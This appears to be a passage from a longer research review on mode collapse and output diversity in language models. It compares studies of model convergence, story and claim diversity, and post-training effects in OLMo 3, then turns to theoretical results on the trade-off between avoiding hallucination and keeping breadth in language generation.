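Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Artificial Hivemind* that different models converge on similar answers, which limits how much variety people can recover by using several models. They collected about 26,000 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations and used 100 of them to test more than 70 models, reporting 25 in detail. Each model answered each request 50 times, at a temperature of 1 with nucleus sampling at 90%.

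In 79% of model-request combinations, a model's answers to the same request had an average cosine similarity above 0.8. Answers from two different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. Some answers were identical. For example, two Qwen models wrote the same nine-word motto for a social media page about success. The same company made both models, so this is less surprising than the phrases shared by DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, and OpenAI's GPT-4o in advertising copy for iPhone cases.

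These similarities are much higher than the 0.1 to 0.2 that Jiang and colleagues report for randomly paired answers, but most random pairs answer different requests. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, point out that two answers about the same subject will be more alike than random pairs even if they express different ideas. To estimate how much more, they compared pairs of model answers from the original study that responded to the same request with different ideas.

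| Pairs of answers | Share with similarity above 0.8 |
|---|---|
| Same request, different ideas (sorted by a language model) | 20% |
| Same request, different ideas (sorted by clustering embeddings) | 32% |
| Same request, any ideas (*Artificial Hivemind*) | 61% |

The last figure comes from a test of a sampling method meant to increase variety, and the figure for the ordinary settings was at least as high. By this comparison, the convergence is real but much smaller than the original reference point suggests. A score above 0.8 is also weak evidence that two answers share an idea.

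*Artificial Hivemind* also found that the 50 most similar answers to a request came from about eight models on average. If different models never gave similar answers, all 50 would come from one model. If it made no difference which model wrote an answer, Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that they would come from about 22. The result is therefore evidence of some overlap between models, but not that they are interchangeable.

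In its best-known example, a request for a metaphor about time, *Artificial Hivemind* reported that answers from 25 models formed two clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues found more than two clusters, both in the answers of 15 newer models and in answers from 43 of the original study's models. When they had a language model label what each answer compared time to, 90% of the original study's answers mentioned a river and only 3% mentioned weaving.

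So the two-cluster description was wrong, but the answers were even more concentrated than two equal clusters would be. The newer models were only a little more varied, and 81% of their answers included a river. Counting every metaphor gives an effective number of 6.2, but much of this variety comes from answers that list several. Among the 617 answers that settled on one, the effective number was 1.9.

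Time was also an unusually favourable example, because of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tested, it had the highest average similarity between a model's own answers. Yet time was among the most diverse topics by two other measures, which count the directions in which embeddings vary. Answers can cluster tightly around the river metaphor and still differ in many small ways, so variation in many directions doesn't guarantee many ideas.

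Neither study shows that the models are less varied than people. The river is one of the oldest metaphors for time, and many people might choose it too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers for comparison but discarded them because they suspected that most of the people they recruited online had submitted text from a language model.

### Stories compared with human stories

Stories that people wrote for other readers are a better human comparison. Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, used 44 prompts from a Reddit forum where people write short stories on a suggested theme. They chose popular stories of 200 to 300 words. To limit copying between writers, they paired only stories posted within 15 minutes of each other. Ten models then wrote two stories for each prompt.

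The researchers showed people a reference story and two others, and asked which of the two had a narrative more similar to the reference. They did not ask anyone to score creativity. Two people independently judged 100 such comparisons and agreed on 86% of them.

| Reference story | The choice | How often people chose the model's story |
|---|---|---|
| By a model | Another model or a human | 91% |
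| By a model | The same model or a human | 100% |
| By a human | A model or another human | 73% |

The second and third rows come from only 7 and 11 comparisons, so Thennal D K and Hatzel also automated the task. They used GPT-5 to break each story into its themes, actions and outcomes, and compared embeddings of those components. This method matched the human choices 82% of the time. By this measure, a human story was closer to another human's story than to a model's in only 31% of about 53,000 comparisons. For most of the models, a story was closer to another story by the same model than to one by a human or a different model 80% to 90% of the time.

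A human story is usually closer to a model's story than to another person's. This can happen if the model's story is near the average of the human ones, because the average of a scattered group is often closer to each member than the members are to one another. For example, if four stories sit at the corners of a square with sides of length 1, each is 0.71 from the centre but at least 1 from every other story. Thennal D K and Hatzel conclude that the leading models write something like this "mean" story. Smaller models wrote stories that were less like human ones but still resembled each other.

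Comparing one model's stories with those of different people is somewhat unfair, because one person's stories would probably resemble each other too. The first row of the table avoids this problem because it involves two different models. The study is also limited because its human writers were amateurs and its stories were short. We can't tell from it how much of the sameness comes from post-training, because it had no base model for comparison. The one the researchers tried did not write coherent stories.

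*Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026) analyzed 20,000 stories from four current models, by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI. It found that 88.3% of the stories contained at least one of 11 words, including names, places and professions, and more than half featured a lighthouse. All 11 words were far more common in the stories than in contemporary English literature. The study suggests that training models to avoid copyrighted characters and adult content may have caused this, but it did not test the idea.

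### Claims compared with a web search

Repeated metaphors and lighthouses are evidence of mode collapse, but a loss of variety in the knowledge models express is a larger worry. Wright and colleagues tested for this most directly, using 27 models from four families (Llama, Gemma, Qwen and OpenAI's GPT) and 155 topics, such as democracy, the Berlin Wall and K-pop. To imitate many people asking about the same thing, they inserted each topic into 200 requests based on real conversations. The answers contained about 70 million claims.

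A fair comparison needs an adjustment for sample size. Two hundred answers may include nearly everything a repetitive model would claim about a topic, but only a small part of what a varied model would. Wright and colleagues therefore estimated what share of each model's full range of claims its sample had captured, mainly from the number of claims that appeared only once. They then reduced the samples until the estimated share was the same for every model.

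Wright and colleagues' baseline was the text of the top 20 or 40 Google results for the name of the topic. GPT-5, the most varied model, had an effective number of 2,621 claims per topic, 16% fewer than the 3,110 for 40 web pages. (They give the gap as 18.6%, which is how many more claims the search had than GPT-5.) The true gap is probably larger, because the search samples captured less of their full range than the models' samples did.

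Most models were much further behind, averaging about 940 claims. Letting them consult the 20 web pages while they answered added about 660 claims. Smaller models made more varied claims than larger ones, perhaps because larger models memorise more and so repeat the same well-known facts.

Newer versions generally produced more varied outputs in three of the four families, with sharp increases for Gemma 3 and GPT-5. Variety changed little in the Qwen models and fell in the largest Llama models. Longer answers may explain part of the improvement, since they leave room for less familiar details.

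The models' claims also differed considerably from one another, so asking several models could broaden what a person learns. This result is more hopeful than the one in *Artificial Hivemind*, but the two are compatible, because two answers about the Berlin Wall can have similar embeddings and still mention different facts.

For some countries, the models leave out more of what is in the local-language Wikipedia than of what is in the English one. Wright and colleagues checked the models' claims about people and events in eight countries against both versions. The claims covered significantly more of the English version for five countries and significantly more of the local version for none. The requests were in English, which may account for some of the difference.

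The gap between models and the web doesn't necessarily mean that models have lost knowledge, because errors, outdated facts and irrelevant details in forty web pages can also add to the number of distinct claims. The study also compared the models with a web search rather than with their training data or base models. It therefore measures the variety users would gain by searching and doesn't show how much training removed.

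### Similar meaning in different forms

Qiu and colleagues argue that models can be alike in some ways and different in others. They compared 18 models on 279 open-ended requests, with at least 30 answers from each model to each request. For each of 25 properties, they measured the average distance D between two answers from the same model, two answers from different models, and two answers drawn at random from all requests and models. They combined these as

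N = (D_random − D_between) / (D_random − D_within)

N is 1 if answers from different models are as alike as answers from one model, and 0 if they are no more alike than random pairs.

| Property | Same model | Different models | Random pairs | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding of the whole answer | 0.101 | 0.176 | 0.895 | 0.905 |
| Content, sentence by sentence | 0.263 | 0.321 | 0.559 | 0.805 |
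| Shared word sequences (BLEU) | 0.837 | 0.939 | 0.992 | 0.341 |
| Use of headings | 0.080 | 0.404 | 0.507 | 0.242 |
| Opening phrases | 0.068 | 0.324 | 0.357 | 0.115 |

Qiu and colleagues conclude that models "say similar things in different words". On average, the headings and opening phrases of answers from two different models differ about five times as much as those of two answers from the same model.

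The conclusion about meaning is less secure because the random pairs used to calculate N mostly answer different requests. This puts them very far apart in meaning, which pushes N towards 1. The reference point in *Artificial Hivemind* had the same weakness. Opening phrases depend much less on the request, so their N is not inflated in this way. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the reference works less well for properties that depend heavily on the request, such as meaning.

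Measured by distance, however, the embeddings of answers from two different models are 74% further apart than those of answers from the same model, whereas the BLEU distance is only 12% greater. One reason the BLEU difference is small is that even a single model rarely repeats its exact wording, which leaves little room for different models to be further apart. Different models do give answers with similar meanings, but these figures can't show that their answers are more alike in meaning than in wording.

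How much models seem to be converging over time also depends on the test. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) compared 68 models that 12 developers released between March 2023 and July 2026. One test asked for unusual uses for everyday objects, and the other used the 100 requests from *Artificial Hivemind*. The average embedding distance between models from different developers fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40 on the first test, but only from about 0.34 to 0.32 on the second. Each model answered each request once, so the study couldn't measure how much a model repeated itself.

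Qiu and colleagues found a similar trend in 15 open models, one from each of five families in each year from 2024 to 2026. Embedding distance between models fell by 10%, but the sentence-by-sentence measure, which had matched human judgments of meaning better, rose by 9.6%. Models moved further apart on 14 of the 21 properties for which the distance between them changed significantly.

Within a single model, the trend was more consistent. Of the 22 properties that changed significantly, 17 became more uniform. Asking one of these newer models the same question ten times will therefore tend to produce more similar answers than asking an older one, while switching to another model may add more variety than it used to. The models were mostly small and their sizes varied from year to year, so the trend may not hold for the largest systems.

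Qiu and colleagues also followed two models, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, through post-training. The embedding distance between them fell from 0.252 after training on example answers to 0.172 after training on preferences, and to 0.164 after a final round of reinforcement learning. The models also became more alike on the sentence-by-sentence and word-overlap measures. This is consistent with the idea that preference training steers models towards the same typical answers, though two models are too few to establish it.

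### When people write with AI

Repetitive outputs matter more if people adopt them, and many people ask models for ideas. About 15% of the open-ended requests that Jiang and colleagues collected involved brainstorming.

Patel and colleagues describe an experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which some writers could see AI-generated story ideas and others worked alone. Readers rated the stories by writers with access to AI as more creative and better written, but those stories were more similar to one another. Each writer could therefore benefit while the group produced less variety, and no individual writer would have noticed the loss.

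The same pattern appears when models work without people. Patel and colleagues cite research on a creativity test in which participants list words as unrelated to each other as possible. Models scored above the average person and below the most creative people, but more than 90% of the models' lists included the word "ocean".

This lack of variety may also affect what people learn. According to Wright and colleagues, a 2025 study by Melumad and Yun found that people who relied on language models developed a shallower and less original understanding of a topic than people who used a traditional web search. The narrower range of claims may not be the only cause, because reading a summary also takes less effort than comparing several web pages.

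## Whether the lost variety was mostly error

Suppose ten people ask a base model what causes the tides. Five answers mention the Moon's gravity, two blame the wind, one turns into an advertisement for a beach hotel, and two list more exam questions instead of answering. After post-training, all ten answers explain the Moon's gravity. Almost any measure of diversity would show a large fall, even though no useful answer was lost.

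The rival claim is that most of the lost variety was error. Many of a base model's answers are wrong, irrelevant or incoherent, so a better model has to look less varied. *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models* (2024) warns that noisy text can raise a diversity score, and recommends checking that texts meet a basic standard of quality before measuring their variety.

If the lost variety was mostly error, the loss should mostly disappear when researchers compare only good answers. Accuracy alone can't show whether it does, because two models that are equally likely to be correct on each attempt have the same pass@k, even if one always gives the same correct solution and the other gives many (*What pass@k Cannot Measure*, 2026).

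### One long answer instead of several short ones

In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) checked whether post-training had removed useful information. They compared the 7-billion-parameter base version of Llama 2 with Llama 2 Chat, Meta's post-trained version. The models answered 434 questions on disputed subjects, such as whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's Ark, and 50 open-ended questions, such as who was the greatest woman in history. Each model answered each question five times.

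| Questions | Model | Word overlap between answers | Average length in words | Helpfulness (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disputed | Base | 0.17 | 37 | 2.2 |
| Disputed | Chat | 0.36 | 412 | 4.8 |
| Open-ended | Base | 0.11 | 149 | 3.1 |
| Open-ended | Chat | 0.34 | 552 | 4.9 |

The Chat model's answers were more alike than the base model's, but also much longer. On the open-ended questions, Lake and colleagues had GPT-4 judge whether a Chat answer covered everything in a base answer, and how helpful the base answer was. Base answers that contained something the Chat answer lacked tended to be unhelpful. On the disputed questions, most base answers argued for either yes or no, while the Chat model usually presented both sides.

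Lake and colleagues describe this as a move from distributional pluralism, where different answers express different views, to Overton pluralism, where one answer covers several views. In their account, users learn more from the Chat model if they ask once, and lose little by using it even if they ask five times.

The difference in length makes the comparison harder to interpret, because a 412-word answer will cover most of what a 37-word answer says regardless of how training changed the model's range of ideas. GPT-4 may also have given good but unusual suggestions lower scores because the base model expressed them badly. And a balanced summary suits a question with two familiar sides better than a request for a new hypothesis, where five similar summaries are no more useful than one.

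### How varied the base model's ideas were

Lake and colleagues also tested whether a base model could imitate the Chat model without further training. They gave it examples of Chat answers to similar questions, plus a summary of the answer it had to imitate. The word overlap between its answers and the real Chat answers was 0.33 on the open-ended questions and 0.31 on the disputed ones, almost as high as the overlap between two Chat answers (0.34 and 0.36).

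This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the summary already contained much of the content. The base model's figures also come from the closest of five attempts, while the Chat model's are averages over all pairs. Still, a base model can evidently produce this kind of answer when prompted clearly enough.

Fortier, Chen and West (2026) argue in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* that base models already have the tendencies that make post-trained models repetitive. They trained the 8-billion-parameter base version of Llama 3.1 on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors in the format "[topic] is a [something]". None of the metaphors concerned the five test topics or used the comparisons the researchers expected to be most common. Yet the model tended to repeat one comparison per topic for time, nostalgia, doubt and language. Only its metaphors for hope were more varied.

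Fortier and colleagues then added one food metaphor for each topic, such as time as a sandwich. The model didn't adopt any of them, and 48% of its metaphors for time still involved a river. By contrast, a single example of a comparison that the model already favoured made that comparison much more common. But five to seven copies of an implausible metaphor for time were enough to make the model use it, so they go too far in concluding that training on example answers can amplify sameness but can't introduce it.

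If they are right about the base model's preferences, studies that compare post-trained models with a raw base model overstate the loss of ideas, because part of the base model's variety comes from not attempting the task. Once it reliably writes a metaphor, it often chooses the river too. The preference for 7 that West and Potts found follows the same pattern.

### Where OLMo 3 lost its variety

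To measure how much of the loss is error, researchers need many answers from the same model before and after each training stage, and a way to grade them. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) did this in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* with 13 versions of OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Each version gave 16 answers to every prompt in 15 tasks, including mathematics, programming, summaries, stories and questions about contested values.

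The comparison covers the base model and three lines of post-trained models. Think models write out their reasoning before they answer, and Instruct models answer directly. Both were trained on example answers, then on preferences, then with reinforcement learning. RL-Zero models were trained from the base model with reinforcement learning alone. The table shows the change in diversity at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity. Diversity here is the average embedding distance between final answers.

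| Line | Example answers | Preferences | Reinforcement learning | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | None | None | −7 | 93% |

Across the tasks, the number of effective modes fell from about 3.4 in the base model to about 1.8 in the final Think and Instruct models. Wording did not become more uniform overall, and on many tasks the post-trained models varied their phrasing more while expressing fewer distinct meanings.

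Karouzos and colleagues link the Think line's early collapse to its example answers, which came from only two other models. The Instruct line's examples came from more sources. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data, because the Instruct line started from the already collapsed Think model. The Instruct examples restored some of the lost variety, but they also differed in other ways, such as leaving out the reasoning.

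Reinforcement learning did not seem to narrow the RL-Zero models, but it had not improved them much either. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they were right on 50% to 61% of single attempts, compared with 56% for the base model, 80% for Instruct and 93% for Think. Training that changes a model's answers so little is likely to preserve their variety.

Another experiment gives some support, at least for summaries, to the claim that the lost variety was mostly error. When Karouzos and colleagues made the Think models answer without reasoning first, the diversity of the models' summaries of a set of Reddit posts doubled from 0.16 to 0.32, close to the base model's 0.35, although they report that this change never restored variety. The summaries also got worse, and the share that a language model preferred to a human-written reference fell from 38% to 13%.

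All the models ran at a temperature of 0.6. Switching the base model to its recommended settings, which include a temperature of 1, made it only about 14% more varied, so the choice of temperature doesn't explain its large lead. The researchers did not report the same check for the post-trained models, which might recover some variety at higher temperatures.

Model size could matter more. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) found that the outputs of larger post-trained models varied less in meaning, apparently because these models fit the post-training data more closely. Fortier and colleagues also looked at OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 models with up to 70 billion parameters and found that answers to open-ended requests were already very similar after training on example answers.

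### Variety among correct answers

Six of the tasks have answers that a program can mark as right or wrong. For these, Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity among all 16 answers and among the correct ones alone. The fall among correct answers is real narrowing, and they attribute the rest of the overall fall to the removal of errors.

On MBPP, a set of short programming problems, the base model's diversity was 0.291 among all answers and 0.196 among correct ones. For the final Instruct model, the figures were 0.069 and 0.058. Diversity therefore fell by 0.222 among all answers and by 0.138 among correct ones, so real narrowing accounts for 0.138/0.222, or 62%, of the loss.

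Karouzos and colleagues give the share as 38%, which is 100% minus 62%, so they may have swapped the two parts. The last column below applies the same calculation to the final Think and Instruct models on the other tasks.

| Task | Real narrowing, as reported | Real narrowing, from the diversity scores |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval (instructions a program can check, such as length limits) | 83% | 91–95% |
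| Mathematics (three sets of problems) | 57–64% | 60–71% |
| MBPP (programming) | 38% | 62–65% |
| HumanEval (programming) | Under 10% | About 10% |

Most of the lost variety on IFEval and in mathematics was not error, whichever set of figures is used. The same is true of MBPP under the recalculated figures, so HumanEval is then the only task where the rival claim clearly holds.

The HumanEval result is also the least secure. A problem counts towards diversity among correct answers only if the model solved it at least twice, and the base model rarely solved any. Karouzos and colleagues give its accuracy as 18% in this analysis but 1.6% elsewhere. The few problems it solved were probably easy, with an obvious solution, so its correct answers may look less varied than they would on the full set, which would make the narrowing look smaller than it was.

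On HumanEval, the Think model's correct programs were only slightly more alike in structure than the base model's, which fits the small share of real narrowing there. Karouzos and colleagues measured structural diversity by comparing the programs' syntax trees, which ignore superficial differences in layout. The base model scored 0.59 and the Think model 0.53. On MBPP the score fell from 0.93 for the base model to 0.59 for the Think model, which fits the larger share. The researchers' description of the Think model's HumanEval programs as structurally alike seems to be in tension with the small share, but they compare its 0.53 with a score of 0.89 for more varied models, which comes from MBPP.

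A large share of the loss can still be small in practice. On GSM8K, the base model's correct answers contained only 1.7 effective modes, and the Think model's contained 1.3. Correct answers to a GSM8K problem all end with the same number, so they differ only in their explanations. Embeddings can't reliably distinguish a new method from a new way of describing the old one.

### When errors agree

Wrong answers can also be useful if they differ from one another. In majority voting, a model answers a question several times and the most common answer wins. Suppose 6 of 16 answers are correct. The correct answer wins by 6 votes to 1 if the other ten are all different, but loses by 10 votes to 6 if they are all the same.

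This makes the base model's variety useful in mathematics. On GSM8K, voting raised its accuracy from 56% to 80%, while the Think model gained only 0.4 points. The Think model had little room to improve, but the pattern also appeared between models of similar accuracy. An RL-Zero model and the Think model without its reasoning were both about 49% accurate on algebra problems, and voting added 15 points for the RL-Zero model and 7 for the Think model. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the larger gain to the greater variety of the RL-Zero model's correct answers. Scattered errors are a more direct explanation, since correct answers all count as votes for the same result, however varied they are.

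Voting lowered accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that each invite a common misconception. Karouzos and colleagues argue that the models had converged on the misconception and that collapse therefore amplified the error.

| Model | One answer correct | Majority vote correct | At least one of 16 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 10.0% | 8.6% | 28.5% |
| Instruct | 8.1% | 8.0% | 19.6% |
| Think | 8.6% | 6.9% | 19.3% |

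Voting also hurt the base model, almost as much as it hurt the Think model and more than it hurt the Instruct model. A shared misconception can therefore get more votes than the correct answer even without post-training, as one might expect of models that learn from human writing.

The other columns are stronger evidence against the rival claim. Diversity on these questions fell by 67% in the Instruct model and 79% in the Think model. If the lost answers had been mostly errors, accuracy should have risen, but it fell slightly, and the chance of getting at least one correct answer in 16 attempts fell by about a third. The low scores suggest very strict marking, so the exact figures may not mean much, but the post-trained models clearly lost much of their variety without becoming more accurate.

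### Better stories that repeat

Stories have no correct answer, so Karouzos and colleagues could not separate errors from good variety in the same way. The number of effective modes among 16 stories for the same prompt fell from 6.9 in the base model to about 2.6 in the final Think and Instruct models. Yet a language model used as a judge chose the final models' stories over the base model's more than 97% of the time.

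Some of the base model's variety was probably bad writing. The base model repeated phrases much more than the Think model did, scoring 0.23 for distinct word sequences compared with the Think model's 0.80. The stories differed widely in meaning, so the repetition was probably within each story, like the loops that Holtzman and colleagues found at low temperatures.

However, the 97% doesn't show that the remaining variety was worthless, because comparing single stories can't detect repetition across them. The judge may also have shared human raters' preference for familiar text. To see what a user loses, researchers need to measure how much good stories differ from each other.

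### Counting only good outputs

In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) proposed a measure that gives no credit for the variety of bad outputs. They tested it on programming first, because a computer can check the results. Each of 108 prompts described the kind of input a program would receive but left its purpose open, and each model wrote 32 programs per prompt. A program counted as valid if it ran on every test input without an error. Two programs counted as different if they produced different results.

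The basic measure, called effective semantic diversity, is the number of distinct valid programs divided by the total number of programs. Suppose a base model writes 32 programs, of which 8 are valid and 7 of those are distinct. Its score is 7/32, or 22%. If a post-trained model also writes 32 programs, of which 28 are valid and 14 of those are distinct, its score is 14/32, or 44%. The user gets twice as many distinct valid programs, although the share of valid programs that are distinct has fallen from 88% to 50%.

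The real models followed this pattern. Every kind of post-training raised effective diversity in programming. Among valid programs, models trained on preferences produced more duplicates than models trained only on example answers, but they wrote so many more valid programs that they still produced at least as many distinct ones. Both sides are therefore partly right about programming, because post-training narrows the good outputs but also gives someone who asks a fixed number of times more good ideas to choose from.

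For stories, Shypula and colleagues had a language model score quality and similarity. The score for a pair of stories is

quality of the first × quality of the second × (1 − similarity)

with each term between 0 and 1. They report that preference training increased effective diversity here too, but their raw scores are mixed. The table gives the results for the 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 without example stories in the prompt, on a scale of 0 to 100.

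| Model | Quality | Diversity, ignoring quality | Effective diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 32.2 | 69.7 | 9.9 |
| Tülu, trained on example answers | 58.6 | 60.2 | 19.8 |
| Tülu, also trained on preferences | 88.8 | 30.7 | 18.1 |
| Tülu, also trained by reinforcement learning | 90.7 | 24.8 | 19.0 |
| Meta's own post-trained version | 37.3 | 47.9 | 6.0 |

Training on example answers doubled effective diversity. The later stages made the stories much better but much more alike, and these effects roughly cancelled out. With two other prompts, the three Tülu models also scored within about a point of one another.

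Meta's version and the version with 70 billion parameters each scored below its base model with all three prompts. Meta's models had surprisingly low quality scores for finished chat models, so the prompts may not have suited them. Even so, post-training doesn't reliably increase the variety of good stories.

The measure is also based on a fixed number of outputs, which favours a model that rarely fails. Someone who can easily generate thousands of stories and discard the bad ones might prefer the base model, whose good stories may differ more.

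### When sameness is wanted

Whether a loss of variety matters depends on what the model is asked. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) divides requests into eight kinds according to which differences between answers would be useful. The table shows five of them.

| Kind of request | Example | Useful differences |
|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | What is the largest Spanish-speaking country? | None |
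| Many correct answers | Name one Spanish-speaking country | Other correct answers |
| Problem with one solution | How many divisors does 196 have? | Methods, but not results |
| Creative writing | Tell me a riddle | Tone, genre, theme and so on |
| Advice or opinion | What is a good Mother's Day gift? | Views or perspectives |

General measures of diversity can't capture these distinctions. Jain and colleagues asked 11 people whether the answers in each of 105 pairs were meaningfully different, and compared the majority view with several automatic measures. Embedding distance correlated at 0.78 with the human judgments overall, but at only 0.43 for questions with one correct answer. Language models given the differences that mattered for each kind of request had correlations of 0.90 to 0.94. The OLMo 3 study also relies mainly on embedding distance, so its percentages are rough estimates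 of how much useful variety disappeared.

General attempts to increase variety have the same weakness. When Jain and colleagues raised the temperature or simply asked for diverse responses, models gave about two different answers on average to questions with only one correct answer, so at least one was wrong. When they instead told the models which differences to aim for, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash consistently gave one answer to these questions, but found two or three methods for mathematics problems and wrote more varied stories.

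For GPT-4o, the extra variety caused almost no loss of quality when the judge used a checklist written for each request. The loss was more noticeable in smaller open models, which identified the kind of request correctly only about half the time. The gain in variety may be somewhat inflated, because the judges counted the same differences the prompts specified. But if the variety missing from GPT-4o's ordinary answers had been mostly error, bringing it back should have made the answers clearly worse.

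## The trade-off between avoiding false outputs and covering the true ones

Post-training can remove correct answers along with errors, as it did in OLMo 3, but that loss might be unavoidable. A model that can't precisely separate valid outputs from invalid ones may have to leave out many valid ones to avoid producing false ones. Computer scientists have studied this possibility through proofs about what any program could achieve, even with unlimited computing power.

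### A game of producing valid strings

Most of the proofs concern a game from Kleinberg and Mullainathan's *Language Generation in the Limit* (2024). It starts with a list of candidate sets, each containing infinitely many strings of text. An adversary secretly chooses one as the true set and reveals its members one at a time, in any order, as long as every member appears eventually. After each example, the generator outputs a string that the adversary has not yet revealed, and it is never told whether that string belongs to the true set. The generator wins if, from some point on, all its outputs belong to the true set. Outputs outside the true set stand for hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements.

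Suppose the outputs are numbers instead of strings. The candidate sets are the multiples of 1, the multiples of 2, the multiples of 3 and so on, and the first examples are 12, 24 and 36. The true set could be the multiples of 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 or 12. All six sets contain the multiples of 12, so a generator can output 48 and 60 without risk of error. But if the true set is the multiples of 4, a generator that outputs only multiples of 12 covers just a third of it.

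In this family of sets, more examples restore the missing breadth. The adversary must eventually reveal 4, and then the true set can only be the multiples of 1, of 2 or of 4. These three sets share exactly the multiples of 4, so the generator can now cover the whole true set without risking a false output.

Playing safe in this way doesn't always work. Suppose each candidate is a regular sequence, such as 5, 8, 11, 14, ..., plus any finite number of stray numbers. However many examples the generator has seen, all of them could be strays, so no new number is certain to be valid. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that a generator can still win for this family and every other countable one, meaning any family whose sets can be numbered first, second, third and so on. The result is very general because the sets that computer programs can recognise form a countable family.

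Kleinberg and Mullainathan's generator considers one more candidate set from the list at each step and discards any that conflict with the examples. It keeps a remaining candidate only if it lies inside every earlier one that still fits, so the kept candidates form a sequence of ever smaller sets. The true set eventually joins this sequence permanently, and every set after it contains only valid strings. But the generator cannot identify the true set, so it keeps moving to later sets, and its outputs can shrink to a vanishing share of the valid strings. Kleinberg and Mullainathan compared this to mode collapse and left open whether it was necessary.

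### A family where the missing breadth never returns

*Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (Charikar and Pabbaraju, 2024) describes a simple family of sets for which no generator can reliably cover the whole true set. The family contains the set of all integers and, for each integer, the set of that integer and every larger integer.

The adversary begins by listing 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on. These examples fit the set that starts at 0, so the generator must eventually settle on a plan that includes at most finitely many negative numbers. Once it has, the adversary reveals −1 and goes back to listing numbers from 0 upwards. The examples now fit the set that starts at −1, and the adversary waits for the generator to settle again before revealing −2.

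If this continues forever, every integer appears, so the true set is all the integers. Yet at infinitely many moments, the generator's planned outputs included only finitely many of the numbers below the lowest example so far. If the examples had stopped at any of those moments, the generator would have missed infinitely many valid numbers.

This trick doesn't work on the sets of multiples, because each one has a finite list of members that no candidate strictly inside it fully contains. For the multiples of 4, the number 4 alone is enough. The set of all integers has no such list, since any finite list of integers also fits the smaller set that starts at the lowest number on the list.

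The computer scientist Dana Angluin showed in 1980 that the existence of such clues determines whether an algorithm can eventually identify the true set from examples. Most families of interest fail her test, including the regular languages, which are among the simplest that computer scientists study.

### What the impossibility theorems cover

*On the Limits of Language Generation* replaces the adversary with random examples, drawn independently from a distribution that covers the whole true set and nothing else. A generator is consistent if the probability that it can output anything false or already in its training set falls to zero as the number of examples grows. It has breadth if the probability that it can output every unseen member of the true set rises to one.

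A generator that lacks breadth, like the model that stopped producing maples, has infinite forward KL divergence, and one that can produce invalid strings has infinite reverse KL divergence.

The main theorem is that no generator in a broad class can achieve both consistency and breadth on a family that fails Angluin's test. The class contains every generator for which a program can determine whether a given string is a possible output. That includes any model that produces one token at a time with finite computation per token, as ordinary language models do. Consistency alone is much easier to achieve, since for every countable family there is a generator whose chance of failure falls exponentially with the number of examples.

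Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On Characterizations for Language Generation*, then removed the restriction on generators. They showed that a generator in the original game can achieve both consistency and full breadth if and only if the family passes Angluin's test. The same proof implies that, on a family that fails the test, no generator can guarantee that its perplexity will eventually be lower on the true set than on every other candidate.

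Letting the generator miss a finite number of valid strings helps with some families. In an example from Charikar and Pabbaraju, the true set is either all the integers or all the integers except one. This family fails Angluin's test, but a generator that ignores the examples and lists 0, −1, 1, −2, 2 and so on makes at most one mistake. No generator can meet even this looser standard for the family of regular languages.

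*On the Limits of Language Generation* shows that a generator can achieve both consistency and breadth on every countable family if it also sees negative examples, which are strings labelled as invalid. In the integer example, the generator can assume that every integer is valid until it sees one labelled invalid. If the true set starts at −5, the labels will eventually show that −5 is valid and −6 is not, so the generator can identify where the set starts.

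The paper suggests that human feedback in post-training can play this role, so feedback could in principle reduce errors without reducing variety. But the theorem assumes correct labels that eventually cover every string, whereas human raters compare a limited number of answers and may penalise a valid answer because it is unfamiliar.

### Covering half of the true set

Full breadth is a demanding standard, since a generator fails it by missing a single string. Kleinberg and Wei (2025), in *Density Measures for Language Generation*, asked instead what share of the true set a generator covers. They put the members of the true set in a fixed order, for example by importance, and let O be everything the generator ever outputs. The lower density of O is

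lim inf (number of the first N members that are in O) / N, as N → ∞

A lower density of 1/8 means that, for any level below 1/8, the generator's share of the first N members eventually stays above that level as N grows. Kleinberg and Wei built a generator that makes only finitely many errors and guarantees this density on every countable family. A second paper of theirs, *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* (2025), raised the guarantee to 1/2.

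No generator can guarantee covering more than half of the true set, even if it is given that set. The adversary can take half the members by always revealing the first one that neither player has used yet. The one-half ceiling therefore comes from the rules of the game and is not an estimate of how much real models lose.

With sets of integers, a generator can keep substantial breadth without making errors forever. Each time a new lowest number appears, it can guess a batch of lower numbers. If the true set has a lowest member, new lows eventually stop appearing, so the generator stops guessing and makes only finitely many errors. If the true set is all the integers, every guess is right. Kleinberg and Wei's general method similarly returns to larger candidate sets again and again, but makes errors only finitely often.

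This result is compatible with the impossibility theorems because it counts everything the generator outputs over an infinite run, while new examples keep arriving. Full breadth concerns what the generator could output if the examples stopped. Kleinberg and Wei also proved that, in some families, a generator that names a candidate set at each step must keep returning to sets that cover an arbitrarily small share of the true one. A fully trained language model resembles a generator stopped at one step, so the one-half guarantee does not apply to it.

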